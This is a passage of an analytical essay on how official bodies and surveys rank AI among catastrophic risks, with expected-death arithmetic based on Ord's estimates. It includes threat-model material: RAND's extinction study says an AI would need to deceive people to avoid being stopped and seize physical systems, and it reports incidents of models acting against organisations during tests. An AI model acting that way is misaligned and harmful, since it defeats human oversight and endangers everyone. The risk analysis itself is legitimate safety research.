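In 2026 the board discussed nuclear weapons first, then climate change, biological threats and AI. It gave two paragraphs of the main statement to each of the first three and one to AI, although one of the biological paragraphs also mentions AI. This may mean that the board considers AI the least serious of the four threats.

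The order of the subjects probably reflects history as well as importance, since the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists took up nuclear weapons in 1945 and climate change about sixty years later. The length given to each subject is no more reliable as a guide to importance, because wars and treaties gave the board many nuclear events to report in 2025, and a year with more events isn't necessarily one with more risk. The specialists may also have divided the subjects among themselves, since the Bulletin's 2026 page on nuclear risk mentions AI only once, as an area of competition between countries, while its technology page treats AI in nuclear command as a serious danger.

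The board's wording is more tentative about AI than about nuclear weapons. In 2025 it wrote without qualification that the nuclear powers were investing in weapons that "can destroy civilization". In 2026 it described AI only as a "potential threat" and said the use of AI to design pathogens concerned "some researchers".

The board does discuss speculative dangers. In 2026 it devoted a whole paragraph to mirror life, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural organisms. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but the board called the possibility a "potentially existential threat to all life on Earth". It said such a cell could escape the normal controls on growth, spread through every ecosystem and kill people, animals and plants on a vast scale. It gave no comparable account of how AI could cause extinction, so it seems less persuaded of that risk, or less able to agree on it. Scientists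 from nine countries had jointly warned about mirror life, whereas in 2024 the board had found experts divided over AI.

This suggests that the board is more worried about nuclear war than about AI, the reverse of Ord's ranking. The inference is fairly weak, because the whole board has to agree on each statement and one member's objection could remove a sentence. The disappearance of "highly speculative" in 2026 is similarly hard to interpret. The board may have come to take existential risk from AI more seriously, it may have lost interest in the question, or John Mecklin, who edits the statements, may have needed the space.

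### Objections to the Clock

The most obvious objection to the Clock is that it looks like a measurement but has no scale. PBS reported that the Bulletin had switched from minutes to seconds in recent years to deal with rapid global changes. The switch also made the settings look more precise. In 2025 the board moved the hands by one second, and no outsider could check whether one was a better choice than none or five. According to UChicago News, Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's current president, calls the Clock "a metaphor for the amount of danger that we're in". That answers anyone who expects a forecast, but it does little to explain why the setting changed from 89 seconds to 85.

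The threats also develop over very different periods. The board wrote in 2025 that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear "at any moment", and in the same statement discussed the effect of climate change on incomes by the middle of the century. Its remark about succeeding generations of AI models included no timeframe. A hazard that could kill millions today and one that might do so in 2050 both affect the position of the clock's hand. Bronson explained that the board compares each year with earlier ones, which makes its task more manageable but doesn't determine how much weight a distant danger should get.

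Another complaint is that the warnings are nearly constant. The Clock has stood at 100 seconds or less to midnight since 2020, and the board set it closer than ever before in 2023, 2025 and 2026. If people hear every year that the world has never been in greater danger, they may stop listening. The board has also left itself little room for further moves. A sharp rise in the risk from AI might move the Clock by only a few seconds, which would look much like the moves before it.

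The Bulletin can reply that it has moved the hands back eight times. Bronson said the board might have done so again in 2017, after the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement, if Trump's election hadn't changed the outlook. The recent settings may also be right. Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the board, told UChicago News that for the first time in over half a century, nothing would prevent a runaway nuclear arms race once New START expired.

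The Clock is partly a campaign. PBS calls the Bulletin a "science-oriented advocacy group", and in its 2026 statement the Bulletin asks Congress to repudiate Trump's "war on renewable energy". An organisation that wants governments to act has a reason to make the danger sound urgent, and a reader who disagrees with its politics may discount its judgement of the risks. The Bulletin openly says it wants to spur action, not spread fear, and Holz described the aim in 2025 as starting "a global conversation".

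Advocacy could also affect which AI risks the board chooses to discuss. The Bulletin says its subjects are linked by a belief that "because humans created them, we can control them". This is a sensible starting point for a campaign about warheads or carbon emissions, which governments can limit if they choose to. People who fear loss of control over AI doubt that this belief will always hold for it.

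## Assessments by the United States and other governments

In December 2022 the United States Congress ordered federal officials to assess the risk of human extinction and report back within a year. Congress wanted something much closer to Ord's table than to the British register or the Doomsday Clock. The resulting assessment covers AI and five other hazards, but gives no figure for AI that readers could compare with the others.

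### What Congress ordered

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of a much larger defence bill. Its definition of existential risk, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is narrower than Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which would also include AI systems seizing power and keeping people alive under permanent control. Under the Act, such a takeover would only be a global catastrophic risk, a category for events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide.

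Congress's examples included severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and sudden and severe changes to the climate. It didn't name AI, which comes under "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". Because that category includes accidental threats, it covers loss of control and other unintended harm as well as misuse.

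The secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate the assessment with senior officials from more than a dozen other departments and agencies, from the State Department to NASA. Under the U.S. Code, each report must contain experts' estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. Officials must provide the same estimates for each of the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible". They must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years, explain what prevents them from assessing it better, and list very unlikely threats, which is almost the opposite of the British rule for choosing a scenario.

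Senators had considered a broader version two months earlier, in an October amendment that differs from the law in several ways (Congressional Record, 2022).

| | October 2022 draft | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risk | Events that could harm, set back or destroy civilisation | Events that could harm or set back civilisation |
| What counts as a threat | Significant harm to civilisation or its destruction, or human extinction | Failure of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to civilisation |
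| Forecast of how the risk will change | 30 years | 10 years |
| Outside experts to consult | Experts on global catastrophic and existential risks | Experts on each of the named hazards |
| Who leads | The secretary of homeland security | The secretary and the head of FEMA |

Most of these changes moved the law closer to ordinary emergency planning. A long nationwide power cut could count as a threat under the final wording, though it would be far too small to appear in Ord's table. The change in which experts officials must consult may matter more for AI. Officials have to consult specialists in volcanoes, pandemics and emerging technologies, but no longer have to consult anyone who specializes in comparing these risks. Congress kept the requirement for a 30-year estimate of existential risk.

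The Act also requires officials to add to each of the federal government's operational plans a strategy for meeting people's basic needs, such as food, water and shelter, after a disaster. They must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise, and the secretary must report the results to Congress.

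A strategy like this works for disasters with different causes, so planners can prepare for an AI disaster without knowing how likely it is. If an AI-assisted cyber attack shut down the power grid, people would need the same water and shelter as after an asteroid impact. The strategy would probably help less if AI systems were still interfering with the response. The Act gives the secretary no new powers except to coordinate the work.

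### RAND's six hazards

The Department of Homeland Security published the first assessment at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government, carried it out. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Five of these are on the list in the Act, and AI replaces "emerging technologies". The report has no separate category for nanotechnology, which tied with AI for the largest extinction risk in the 2008 Oxford survey.

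For each hazard, RAND (2024) set out what causes the risk, how uncertain it is and whether it is likely to change in the next decade. It also estimated likelihood and consequences "where feasible". Natural hazards are the easiest to estimate. Geologists can date the deposits from past supereruptions and astronomers can count the asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, so they can estimate how often very large events happen. Historians have records of many pandemics. Nuclear war is harder to estimate because no two nuclear powers have fought one, but researchers at least know how many warheads exist and what each would do.

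AI has no comparable record, and the researchers did not give it a comparable numerical estimate. Their chapter on AI first describes weaknesses of existing systems, including vulnerability to attacks that trick them and errors that are difficult to detect and correct, and then discusses how quickly AI will improve. Estimating a probability would require answering that question first, and in 2024 experts' answers differed by decades.

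The chapter considers AI's role in five kinds of harm: nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, the disruption of society's main systems (government, the economy and critical infrastructure), and "global human disempowerment". The first two are also separate hazards in the assessment, and the third overlaps with climate change. This makes a single figure for AI hard to define as well as estimate. If someone uses AI to design a virus, the deaths could be counted under AI, pandemics or both. British officials avoid this problem by listing such an attack under the weapon used, so they list very little under AI itself.

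Disempowerment is the only item on the list specific to AI, and it is close to the outcome at the centre of Ord's book. Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis includes no comparable risk. RAND's assessment therefore covers both the dangers that other official assessments emphasise and the one that most worries longtermists, but readers can't tell from it which is larger.

RAND said in a newsletter that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the coming decade. The researchers didn't expect supervolcanoes or asteroids to contribute to the increase, so it must come from some or all of the other four threats: AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Ord similarly attributes nearly all of the risk in his table to human activity.

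The assessment and Ord also seem to agree about climate change. Pielke (2024) pointed out in *Global Existential Risks*, an American Enterprise Institute article, that the assessment didn't identify climate change as an existential risk. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000.

### Could AI cause human extinction?

In 2025 RAND published a narrower study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its researchers hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find such a scenario. They reviewed research and interviewed specialists about three possible causes of extinction: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate.

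The researchers found the nuclear scenario the least plausible of the three. Even if an AI system launched every warhead, the blasts, fallout and cold that followed would probably leave survivors somewhere. Pathogens were harder to dismiss, but a disease that killed nearly everyone would still leave isolated groups, and extinction would require finding and killing them too. In the climate scenario, factories secretly make huge quantities of gases with a far stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide. The researchers thought this could eventually make the planet uninhabitable.

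The researchers concluded that causing extinction through AI would be extremely difficult, but they couldn't rule it out. An AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, deceive or persuade people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Several of these steps would take time, which would give people a chance to notice.

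The study examines whether AI could cause human extinction and doesn't estimate how likely that is. It also leaves out much of what Ord counts as existential catastrophe, such as permanent rule by an AI system, which wouldn't require killing everyone on isolated islands. The findings are therefore better evidence against a high chance of extinction than against Ord's estimate of 1 in 10.

### The intelligence agencies' view

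The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, publishes an Annual Threat Assessment of dangers to the United States. *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (Duley, 2026) summarises the March 2026 edition, which starts with threats to the American homeland, such as drug trafficking, terrorism and missiles, then covers AI and quantum computing, cyber attacks, competition in space, the spread of weapons and regional conflicts.

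Most of these categories describe something that a hostile government or group might do. This is a natural way to organise the document, because the agencies exist largely to find out what such people want and can do. Asteroids and supervolcanoes fit badly because they have no intentions for the agencies to uncover. An AI system that escapes its developer's control would fit almost as badly, particularly if the developer were American.

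Duley explains that the intelligence agencies pair AI with quantum computing because they consider both central to strategic competition. In that view, the United States can be in danger because its AI is advancing too slowly. Ord and RAND's researchers were concerned with what the technology might do, regardless of who built it. A large jump in the abilities of American models could therefore be good news in the agencies' assessment and bad news in Ord's and RAND's.

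Duley also stresses that the agencies present cyber attacks, AI, space and regional wars as overlapping threats. AI may therefore affect their view of several categories, as it does in the British register. But the agencies don't try to cover every cause of mass death, so their list can't be used to rank AI against a natural pandemic.

### What officials themselves expect

On 2 September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a survey of people who work in national security. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) highlighted its estimates for loss of control. The full findings are in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

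The institute sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July. About 87% of respondents had worked for the federal government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half of that group had worked at the Defense Department. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals, diplomats and intelligence officials, along with some academics and technical experts.

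Respondents gave very different probabilities for the three AI outcomes they were asked about.

| Outcome | Period | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33%; 87% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% gave at least 10% |
| AI causes human extinction | Within 50 years | A majority gave less than 1% |

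The first result sounds far more alarming than the third, but its meaning depends heavily on how respondents understood "outside human control". The phrase could describe an AI agent that escapes from a test for a weekend or a system that has permanently taken over the world. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends. Respondents may have disagreed about the future or interpreted the phrase differently.

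On 21 July, soon after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that its models had been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had acted against real organisations during tests. Whether these events count as AI operating outside human control depends on how broadly one reads the survey question, because people stopped the systems and nobody died.

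If most respondents had a serious loss of control in mind, they must expect humanity to survive it in nearly every case. Ord is much more pessimistic, and his estimates imply a one in five chance of existential catastrophe if highly capable AI agents arrive.

The extinction question allows a closer comparison with Ord, though still a rough one. If his 10% risk were spread evenly over a century, about 5% would fall in the first 50 years, more than five times what most respondents gave. Part of the gap arises because Ord's figure also includes catastrophes that people survive. The rest probably reflects a real difference in belief. The officials don't seem to think that powerful AI is very far away, since their median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032. Under the timetable in the Act, the government's next assessment of global catastrophic risk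 isn't due to Congress until the end of 2033, after that forecast date.

When respondents chose their top three AI threats to national security, their answers looked more like the intelligence agencies' list. About 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. People gradually giving up control to AI systems tied for third, at 39%, with security weaknesses in the systems themselves. Officials can think a loss of control quite likely and still put misuse first, either because misuse seems more urgent or because their job is to deal with adversaries.

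Some respondents wrote of a slow loss of control. One worried about not knowing what people had handed over to AI, which backup arrangements it had quietly removed and which human skills had faded. Others thought the more immediate danger was that the military would rely on systems that don't work well enough. Several rejected the idea of human-level AI as a guide to policy and suspected companies of defining it to attract investment.

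Respondents were also evenly split on whether there would be reliable warning signs before human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Only 5% were very confident. Asked whether operators could detect an AI agent exceeding its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 26% thought it difficult or impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set the system up. Some pointed out that the government has no agreed procedure for deciding what to do when a warning sign appears.

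### How far to trust the survey

The institute found respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so the sample of American officials wasn't random. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI an important policy issue may be overrepresented. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who think AI is mostly hype had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions, even for $150. Sixteen people answered in interviews, and they may have said what they thought the interviewer would approve of.

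The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also organised a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting forecasts. A sponsor with a strong position could still influence which questions get asked. The survey's low extinction estimates are somewhat reassuring because they don't obviously help the sponsor's case.

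One survey asked respondents to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe and to give the highest risk that society should accept in exchange for leading the world in AI. The project was inspired by Arthur Compton, the physicist who in 1942 had to consider the odds that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and decide whether to go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), announced that a majority of national security experts put the risk at or above their tolerance. This finding was widely publicised but is weaker than it sounds.

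That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Respondents chose from ranges, and nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers. Someone who picked 1–5% twice might have meant a 2% risk and a 4% limit, which would put the risk below the limit. That leaves only about 25 people who clearly thought the risk was greater than society should accept. The institute also found that a quarter of respondents were too uncertain to set any limit.

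The survey is still useful because official documents are usually a single agreed text, which doesn't show what individual officials think. It shows that many experienced officials take loss of control seriously, and that a document focused on adversaries may not cover everything its writers and readers worry about. It can't show how common this concern is among all officials.

### Policy since the assessment

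The government has followed the logic of competition more closely than RAND's assessment. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) In a June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and give soldiers and analysts faster access to the most advanced models.

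Congress has been more cautious about nuclear weapons. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a rule barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate one, but left out a proposal to bar it from nuclear targeting. The surveyed officials would probably approve of the rule, since 96% said that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons. The rule addresses one of the five kinds of harm in RAND's chapter, the easiest to legislate against because the government already controls the weapons.

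The US government was slower to react to the summer's incidents. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, by Sanger and Volz, described almost no substantive response by mid-September, even after more than 1,300 computer scientists had asked the industry to slow down and the government to step in. When a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said he had none, and that his concern was what would happen if the United States didn't "win AI". His answer matches the priorities of the Annual Threat Assessment, but Congress had asked the government to consider extinction regardless of a president's concerns.

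### Canada's list of disruptions

Canada has also put AI on a broad official list, but through a foresight exercise instead of a law. Policy Horizons Canada, a federal organisation that studies possible futures, published *Disruptions on the Horizon* in 2024. The organisation described 35 events and trends that could disrupt the country and surveyed people inside and outside government about each one's likelihood, impact and timing. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" was among the ten with the highest combined scores for likelihood and impact.

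The description is mostly about AI spreading so quickly that society can't keep up, although the name suggests a machine takeover. In this scenario, people don't know where others are using AI, and competition between companies and countries encourages developers to cut corners. That is closer to the World Economic Forum's broad category than to Ord's, so the high score doesn't show that Canadian respondents expected AI to threaten humanity's survival. A world in which people can't tell what is true ranked even higher, much as misinformation outranks AI in the Forum's and the United Nations' surveys.

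Canada's emergency planners use a separate document, the National Risk Profile, which has concentrated on natural hazards such as earthquakes, wildfires and floods. The Canadian government therefore covers sudden disasters in this document and AI in the one about long-term change, which is roughly how the British government divides them.

### What national assessments leave out

New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argue that this is a general weakness of national risk assessments. In a 2023 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, they criticised governments for leaving out almost all of the largest risks, including those that could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. They also said that officials rarely explain or justify the assumptions behind their rankings, such as which scenario to score and how far ahead to look.

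Boyd and Wilson counted harm only to people alive at the time, applied a substantial discount rate to future harm, and used simple estimates of probability and impact. They deliberately avoided the argument, often made by longtermists, that spending on these risks is justified by the many people who might live in the future. They still found that the largest risks deserved far more attention than their absence from national registers suggests. A government can accept that conclusion without being longtermist, because even a small chance of losing the whole population is a large expected loss.

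Boyd and Wilson's argument is strongest for hazards with a reasonably well-founded probability, such as supervolcanoes. For AI, the result depends heavily on the estimate used, and officials who think the chance of extinction is tiny could reasonably reach a different answer. Boyd and Wilson's remedy allows for this disagreement. They want governments to discuss the assumptions openly with experts and the public before ranking any risks, and to make sure first that the list includes every important risk. The American Act does part of this by requiring a list that includes very unlikely threats, but it doesn't include the public discussion.

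In *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, also calls on governments to "move beyond reactive crisis management" and to anticipate risks and coordinate their work better. Governments can anticipate floods by studying earlier ones. For AI, they have only a few incidents to study, all much smaller than the disasters that RAND, Boyd and Wilson had in mind, so they would have to prepare based largely on arguments about what might happen.

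## How scales, time horizons and categories change AI's rank

If British officials accepted every figure in Ord's table but kept their own scoring rules, AI would no longer rank first. They would give an AI catastrophe the highest impact score but a likelihood score of only 2 out of 5, so it would rank below a pandemic, which scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

### From a century to five years

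Ord gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, while officials would need the chance within five. Dividing by 20 gives 0.5%, which is nearly right. For the exact figure, let p be the probability over a long period T. If the risk is the same every year, the probability over a shorter period t is:

1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

Here p is 0.1, T is 100 and t is 5. Humanity has a 90% chance of getting through the century, so its chance of getting through any five years of it is 0.9 to the power of 0.05, or 99.47%. The chance of catastrophe in those five years is therefore 0.53%.

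| Ord's cause | 100 years | Five years | Two years | Likelihood score over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 0.53% | 0.21% | 2 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.002% | 1 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0005% | 0.0002% | 1 |
| All causes | 16.7% | 0.91% | 0.36% | 2 |

Officials would presumably treat a takeover that the system's developers never wanted as an accident and use the five-year figure. They would treat a person's use of AI to seize power as a malicious risk and use the two-year figure of 0.21%. Both figures are in the 0.2–1% band, the two-year one barely. If Ord had written 9% instead of 10%, the two-year figure would be 0.19% and its score would drop to 1.

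Ord's margin of error spans three likelihood scores. Dividing his AI estimate by three gives 0.17% over five years, which scores 1, and multiplying it by three gives 1.8%, which scores 3.

The lowest score also covers very different probabilities. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are more than 300 times as likely as natural ones to cause an existential catastrophe, but both get a 1 because the scale goes no lower.

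A shorter time horizon doesn't change the order of Ord's causes, because it divides each of his figures by roughly the same amount, between 18 and 20. The other periods in use also preserve the order, so AI stays ahead of his other causes at every horizon. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over a century is about 1% over the ten years that the World Economic Forum's respondents consider, 2.5% by the United Nations survey's date of 2050, and 3% over the 30 years in the American law. AI ranks below a pandemic on the British grid because officials are scoring a different event from Ord's, a pandemic that most people survive, which is far more likely than one that ends civilisation.

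### When the risk falls

The even spread is a doubtful assumption for AI. Supervolcanoes are about as likely to erupt in one decade as in the next, but the danger from AI depends on when developers build systems capable of taking control. If the whole 10% falls within the next 20 years, the five-year figure rises to 2.6% and the likelihood score to 3.

Ord's more recent remarks point towards an earlier date. His 2020 figures imply a one in five chance of catastrophe if highly capable AI arrives, and in July 2026 he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI. If any catastrophe follows quickly, the two together give a 10% risk over the next twelve years or so. The five-year risk is then 4.3%, just short of the band that contains the pandemic. To reach that band, the whole 10% would have to fall within about ten years. The 4.3% is not Ord's own estimate, and he has also said that AI's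 current development looks somewhat safer than he once feared, which would reduce the one in five.

The timing could also lower the score. If nobody can build a dangerous enough system for at least five years, the five-year likelihood is close to zero, even if the likelihood over the century is 10%. Officials now update risks whenever the evidence changes, so they could raise the score later. That is soon enough for a hazard they can prepare for in a year or two, for example by buying pumps. But if the best protection is a treaty or research programme that takes ten years, the score would rise too late to prompt anyone to start in time.

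### Where the impact scale stops

The impact scale affects AI's place more than the time horizon does. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* gives five entries the top impact score of 5: a pandemic, a failure of the national electricity network, a nuclear accident in Britain, a radiation release from a nuclear site overseas, and larger attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Human extinction would also score 5. When impact is tied, the more likely event ranks higher, so the pandemic ranks above extinction.

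Extending the scale shows how much it leaves out. The upper limits for deaths at the first four levels are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the one before. If the limits kept rising at this rate instead of stopping, level 5 would end at 5,000 deaths and level 6 at 25,000. A disaster that killed everyone in Britain would be at level 11.

The pandemic would also move up, to level 9, because officials say it could cause up to 840,000 deaths. They assume that half the population falls ill and that 2.5% of those people die.

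Each step on both scales is a factor of about five, so adding a risk's two scores allows a rough comparison of expected deaths. On the official grid, the pandemic gets 4 + 5 = 9 and the AI catastrophe gets 2 + 5 = 7. This two-step gap suggests that the pandemic is about 25 times as serious. On the longer scale, the pandemic gets 4 + 9 = 13 and the AI catastrophe gets 2 + 11 = 13, so the pandemic's lead came entirely from the levels missing from the official grid.

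Officials have little reason to add those levels, because no local council would plan differently for a level 11 disaster than for a level 10 one. But without those levels, the grid is a poor guide to which disaster would be worst.

The Forum's severity scale has a similar ceiling. A respondent who gives extreme weather a 7 can't give extinction anything higher.

### Expected deaths

Bands this wide can hide a large difference, so it's better to calculate the expected deaths by multiplying the chance of each event by the number of people it would kill. The result is an average over many imagined five-year periods, in most of which neither event happens.

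The Office for National Statistics (ONS) report *Provisional population estimate for the UK* (2026) gives a population of 69,484,000 in mid-2025. The pandemic toll of 840,000 comes from the 2025 register and is combined with the 5–25% likelihood that officials gave the scenario in 2026.

| Event | Chance in five years | British deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, bottom of the band | 5% | 840,000 | 42,000 |
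| Pandemic, top of the band | 25% | 840,000 | 210,000 |
| AI catastrophe that kills everyone | 0.53% | 69.5 million | 370,000 |
| AI catastrophe that kills half the population | 0.53% | 34.7 million | 180,000 |

If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, Ord's estimate implies about 1.7 to 9 times as many expected deaths as the pandemic scenario. AI again ranks above the pandemic, even though no one's beliefs have changed and the comparison counts only people already alive.

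But an existential catastrophe needn't kill everyone, and an AI system that seized control might keep most people alive. Ord's 10% covers both extinction and outcomes that people survive, and he doesn't say how many deaths he expects. If the average AI catastrophe killed 58% of the British population, its expected deaths would equal those of a pandemic at the top of the band, and if it killed 12%, those of a pandemic at the bottom.

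The pandemic toll is probably too high as a forecast. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, an online version of the register's entry, says the scenario assumes an "unmitigated" outbreak, without allowing for people changing their behaviour or for successful government action. In a real pandemic, people would stay at home and scientists would work on vaccines, as they did with Covid-19. A lower toll would widen AI's lead. Both calculations also leave out smaller disasters, such as milder pandemics and AI-assisted attacks that kill a few thousand people.

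The comparison depends heavily on Ord's probability. A sceptic who put the risk from AI at 1 in 100 over the century would get a five-year risk of 0.05% and about 35,000 expected deaths, fewer than for the pandemic even at the bottom of its probability band. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, AI ranks above the pandemic throughout that band when the probability of catastrophe over the century is above about 6%, and below it throughout when the probability is under about 1.2%. Between those figures, the ranking depends on how likely the pandemic is.

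### Counting future generations

Longtermists would also count the future generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct. After a pandemic that kills 840,000 people, the more than 68 million survivors can still have children and rebuild what was lost.

How much this adds depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 applied to this century and every later one, humanity would survive for about 550 years on average. If Britain's population stayed the same size and people lived for 80 years, nearly seven more populations of 69.5 million would live in that time. The expected loss from AI over five years would then rise from 370,000 lives to about 2.9 million, which is between 14 and 68 times the loss from the pandemic.

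The expected loss grows quickly with the length of the future, reaching about 37 million British lives if humanity would otherwise last 8,000 years. But expecting a future that long means assuming that the total risk will fall far below 1 in 6 per century. People who think the risk will stay at today's level get a much smaller figure.

Counting future generations also gives more weight to harms that people survive. An AI system that permanently ruled over people and gave them no say in their lives might cause few deaths, but longtermists would still consider most of the future's value lost, because every later generation would live under the same rule.

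Some people don't accept that a life that never begins is a loss in the same way as a death, so they would stop at the earlier calculation. AI can still come first in that calculation on Ord's probabilities, so longtermism strengthens his ranking but isn't essential to it. Boyd and Wilson reached a similar conclusion about the largest risks in general, counting only people alive at the time.

### Would the worst-case rule exclude it?

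All of this assumes that officials would score the AI catastrophe. They might not, because under their worst-case rule they discount highly unlikely variations, and a 0.53% chance seems highly unlikely.

But officials can't be applying those words literally, since they score malicious risks they label "highly unlikely". They also score events less likely than Ord's AI catastrophe. The lowest likelihood band on the 2025 grid, below 0.2%, includes the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory, a large passenger ship accident and an outbreak of African horse sickness. A probability of 0.53% in five years therefore does not by itself rule out inclusion.

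The rule is more likely to exclude an AI catastrophe on the grounds that it is an extreme version of a broader risk. Officials seem to exclude extreme disease scenarios for this reason. The UK government scores a pandemic that kills 2.5% of those who fall ill. It also scores an outbreak of an emerging infection that kills up to 25% of those who catch it, but it assumes that far fewer people are infected, only about 2,000 in Britain. Neither scenario describes a disease as deadly as the emerging infection and as widespread as the pandemic, which would kill about 8.4 million people.

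If officials wrote an entry called "loss of control of an AI system", they would probably choose a similarly moderate scenario. AI agents might spread through several companies' networks and disrupt hospitals and payments for a few weeks before specialists regained control. Planners could use such an entry, but its score would provide almost no information about the outcome in Ord's table, just as the pandemic's score provides almost none about extinction from disease.

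Officials could also score a contained AI incident and a global one separately, as they do for regional and national failures of the electricity network. The two AI incidents would differ at least as much as those failures do. So if officials shared Ord's beliefs, the rule would allow, but not require, them to leave out the catastrophe. They would have to decide whether it was plausible, and no published threshold settles that.

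There is also an earlier obstacle: as a chronic risk, AI doesn't go through this process at all, whatever its probability.

### What averages hide

Averaging survey responses can have a similar effect to excluding extreme outcomes. Suppose 10% of respondents rate a risk 7 on the Forum's seven-point scale because they think it could end civilisation, and the other 90% rate it 3. The average is 3.4. A risk that everyone rates 4 would rank higher, although nobody thinks it would be a disaster. For the two risks to tie, 25% of respondents would have to rate the first one 7, with the rest still rating it 3.

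AI's actual average over two years was 3.50. A panel could produce that average if nearly everyone chose 3 or 4, or if an eighth chose 7 and the rest chose 3. Only the spread of answers would show which happened.

The average also treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. The Forum doesn't tell respondents how much worse each step is. If each step meant five times as much harm, as it does for deaths in the British register, a 7 would be 625 times as bad as a 3. The divisive risk would then average about 63 times the harm of a 3, and the risk that everyone rated 4 would average 5 times. The divisive risk would be more than twelve times as serious as the one ranked above it.

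That calculation gives the worried 10% enormous influence, which makes sense only if they have good reasons for their answers. In a panel of over a thousand people, a few will always expect the worst from something. Averaging the raw scores stops such alarmists from deciding the ranking, but it also hides the views of informed minorities. Publishing the full spread of ratings would show readers when the panel was divided.

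Officials also average scores when they plot related risks as a group, which can understate the worst risk in the group. If one attack scores 5 for impact and another scores 1, the average is 3, which corresponds to between 41 and 200 deaths. But if those attacks killed 1,500 and 5 people, their average toll would be about 750, which scores 4. Officials reduce this problem for unconventional weapons by plotting smaller, medium and larger attacks as separate groups.

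### One technology in many rows

Splitting a risk across categories can hide it without anyone lowering its score. Neither the British register nor the Forum's list has a row for AI's total contribution to cyber attacks, biological weapons, misinformation and war.

The wide likelihood bands in the British register can hide AI's contribution to the three new cyber entries. Suppose each attack has a true likelihood of 12%, within its published band of 5–25%, and AI is responsible for half of that. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one attack that AI made possible would be about 17%. Without AI, each entry would have a likelihood of about 6%, which is still in the same band, so the published grid would look the same.

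The best argument for this arrangement is that planners prepare for consequences, whatever the cause. The UK government's 2026 guide gives national stockpiles and expert response teams as examples of what can help in any emergency. The Cabinet Office also describes the register as a planning tool rather than a prediction, so it has no particular duty to work out how dangerous each technology is.

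A separate row for AI could also cause the same double counting as RAND's categories, since an AI-designed virus could appear under both AI and pandemics.

However, officials don't always group risks by their consequences. The 2025 register has separate entries for a conventional attack on gas infrastructure, a cyber attack on it and an accidental failure, though all three could leave homes without heating. Officials presumably separate them because preventing a bombing takes different people and measures from preventing a software intrusion or a burst pipe. The same reasoning supports a separate entry for AI, since preventing an AI disaster might involve testing models before release or restricting who can use them, and a plan for a power cut would include neither.

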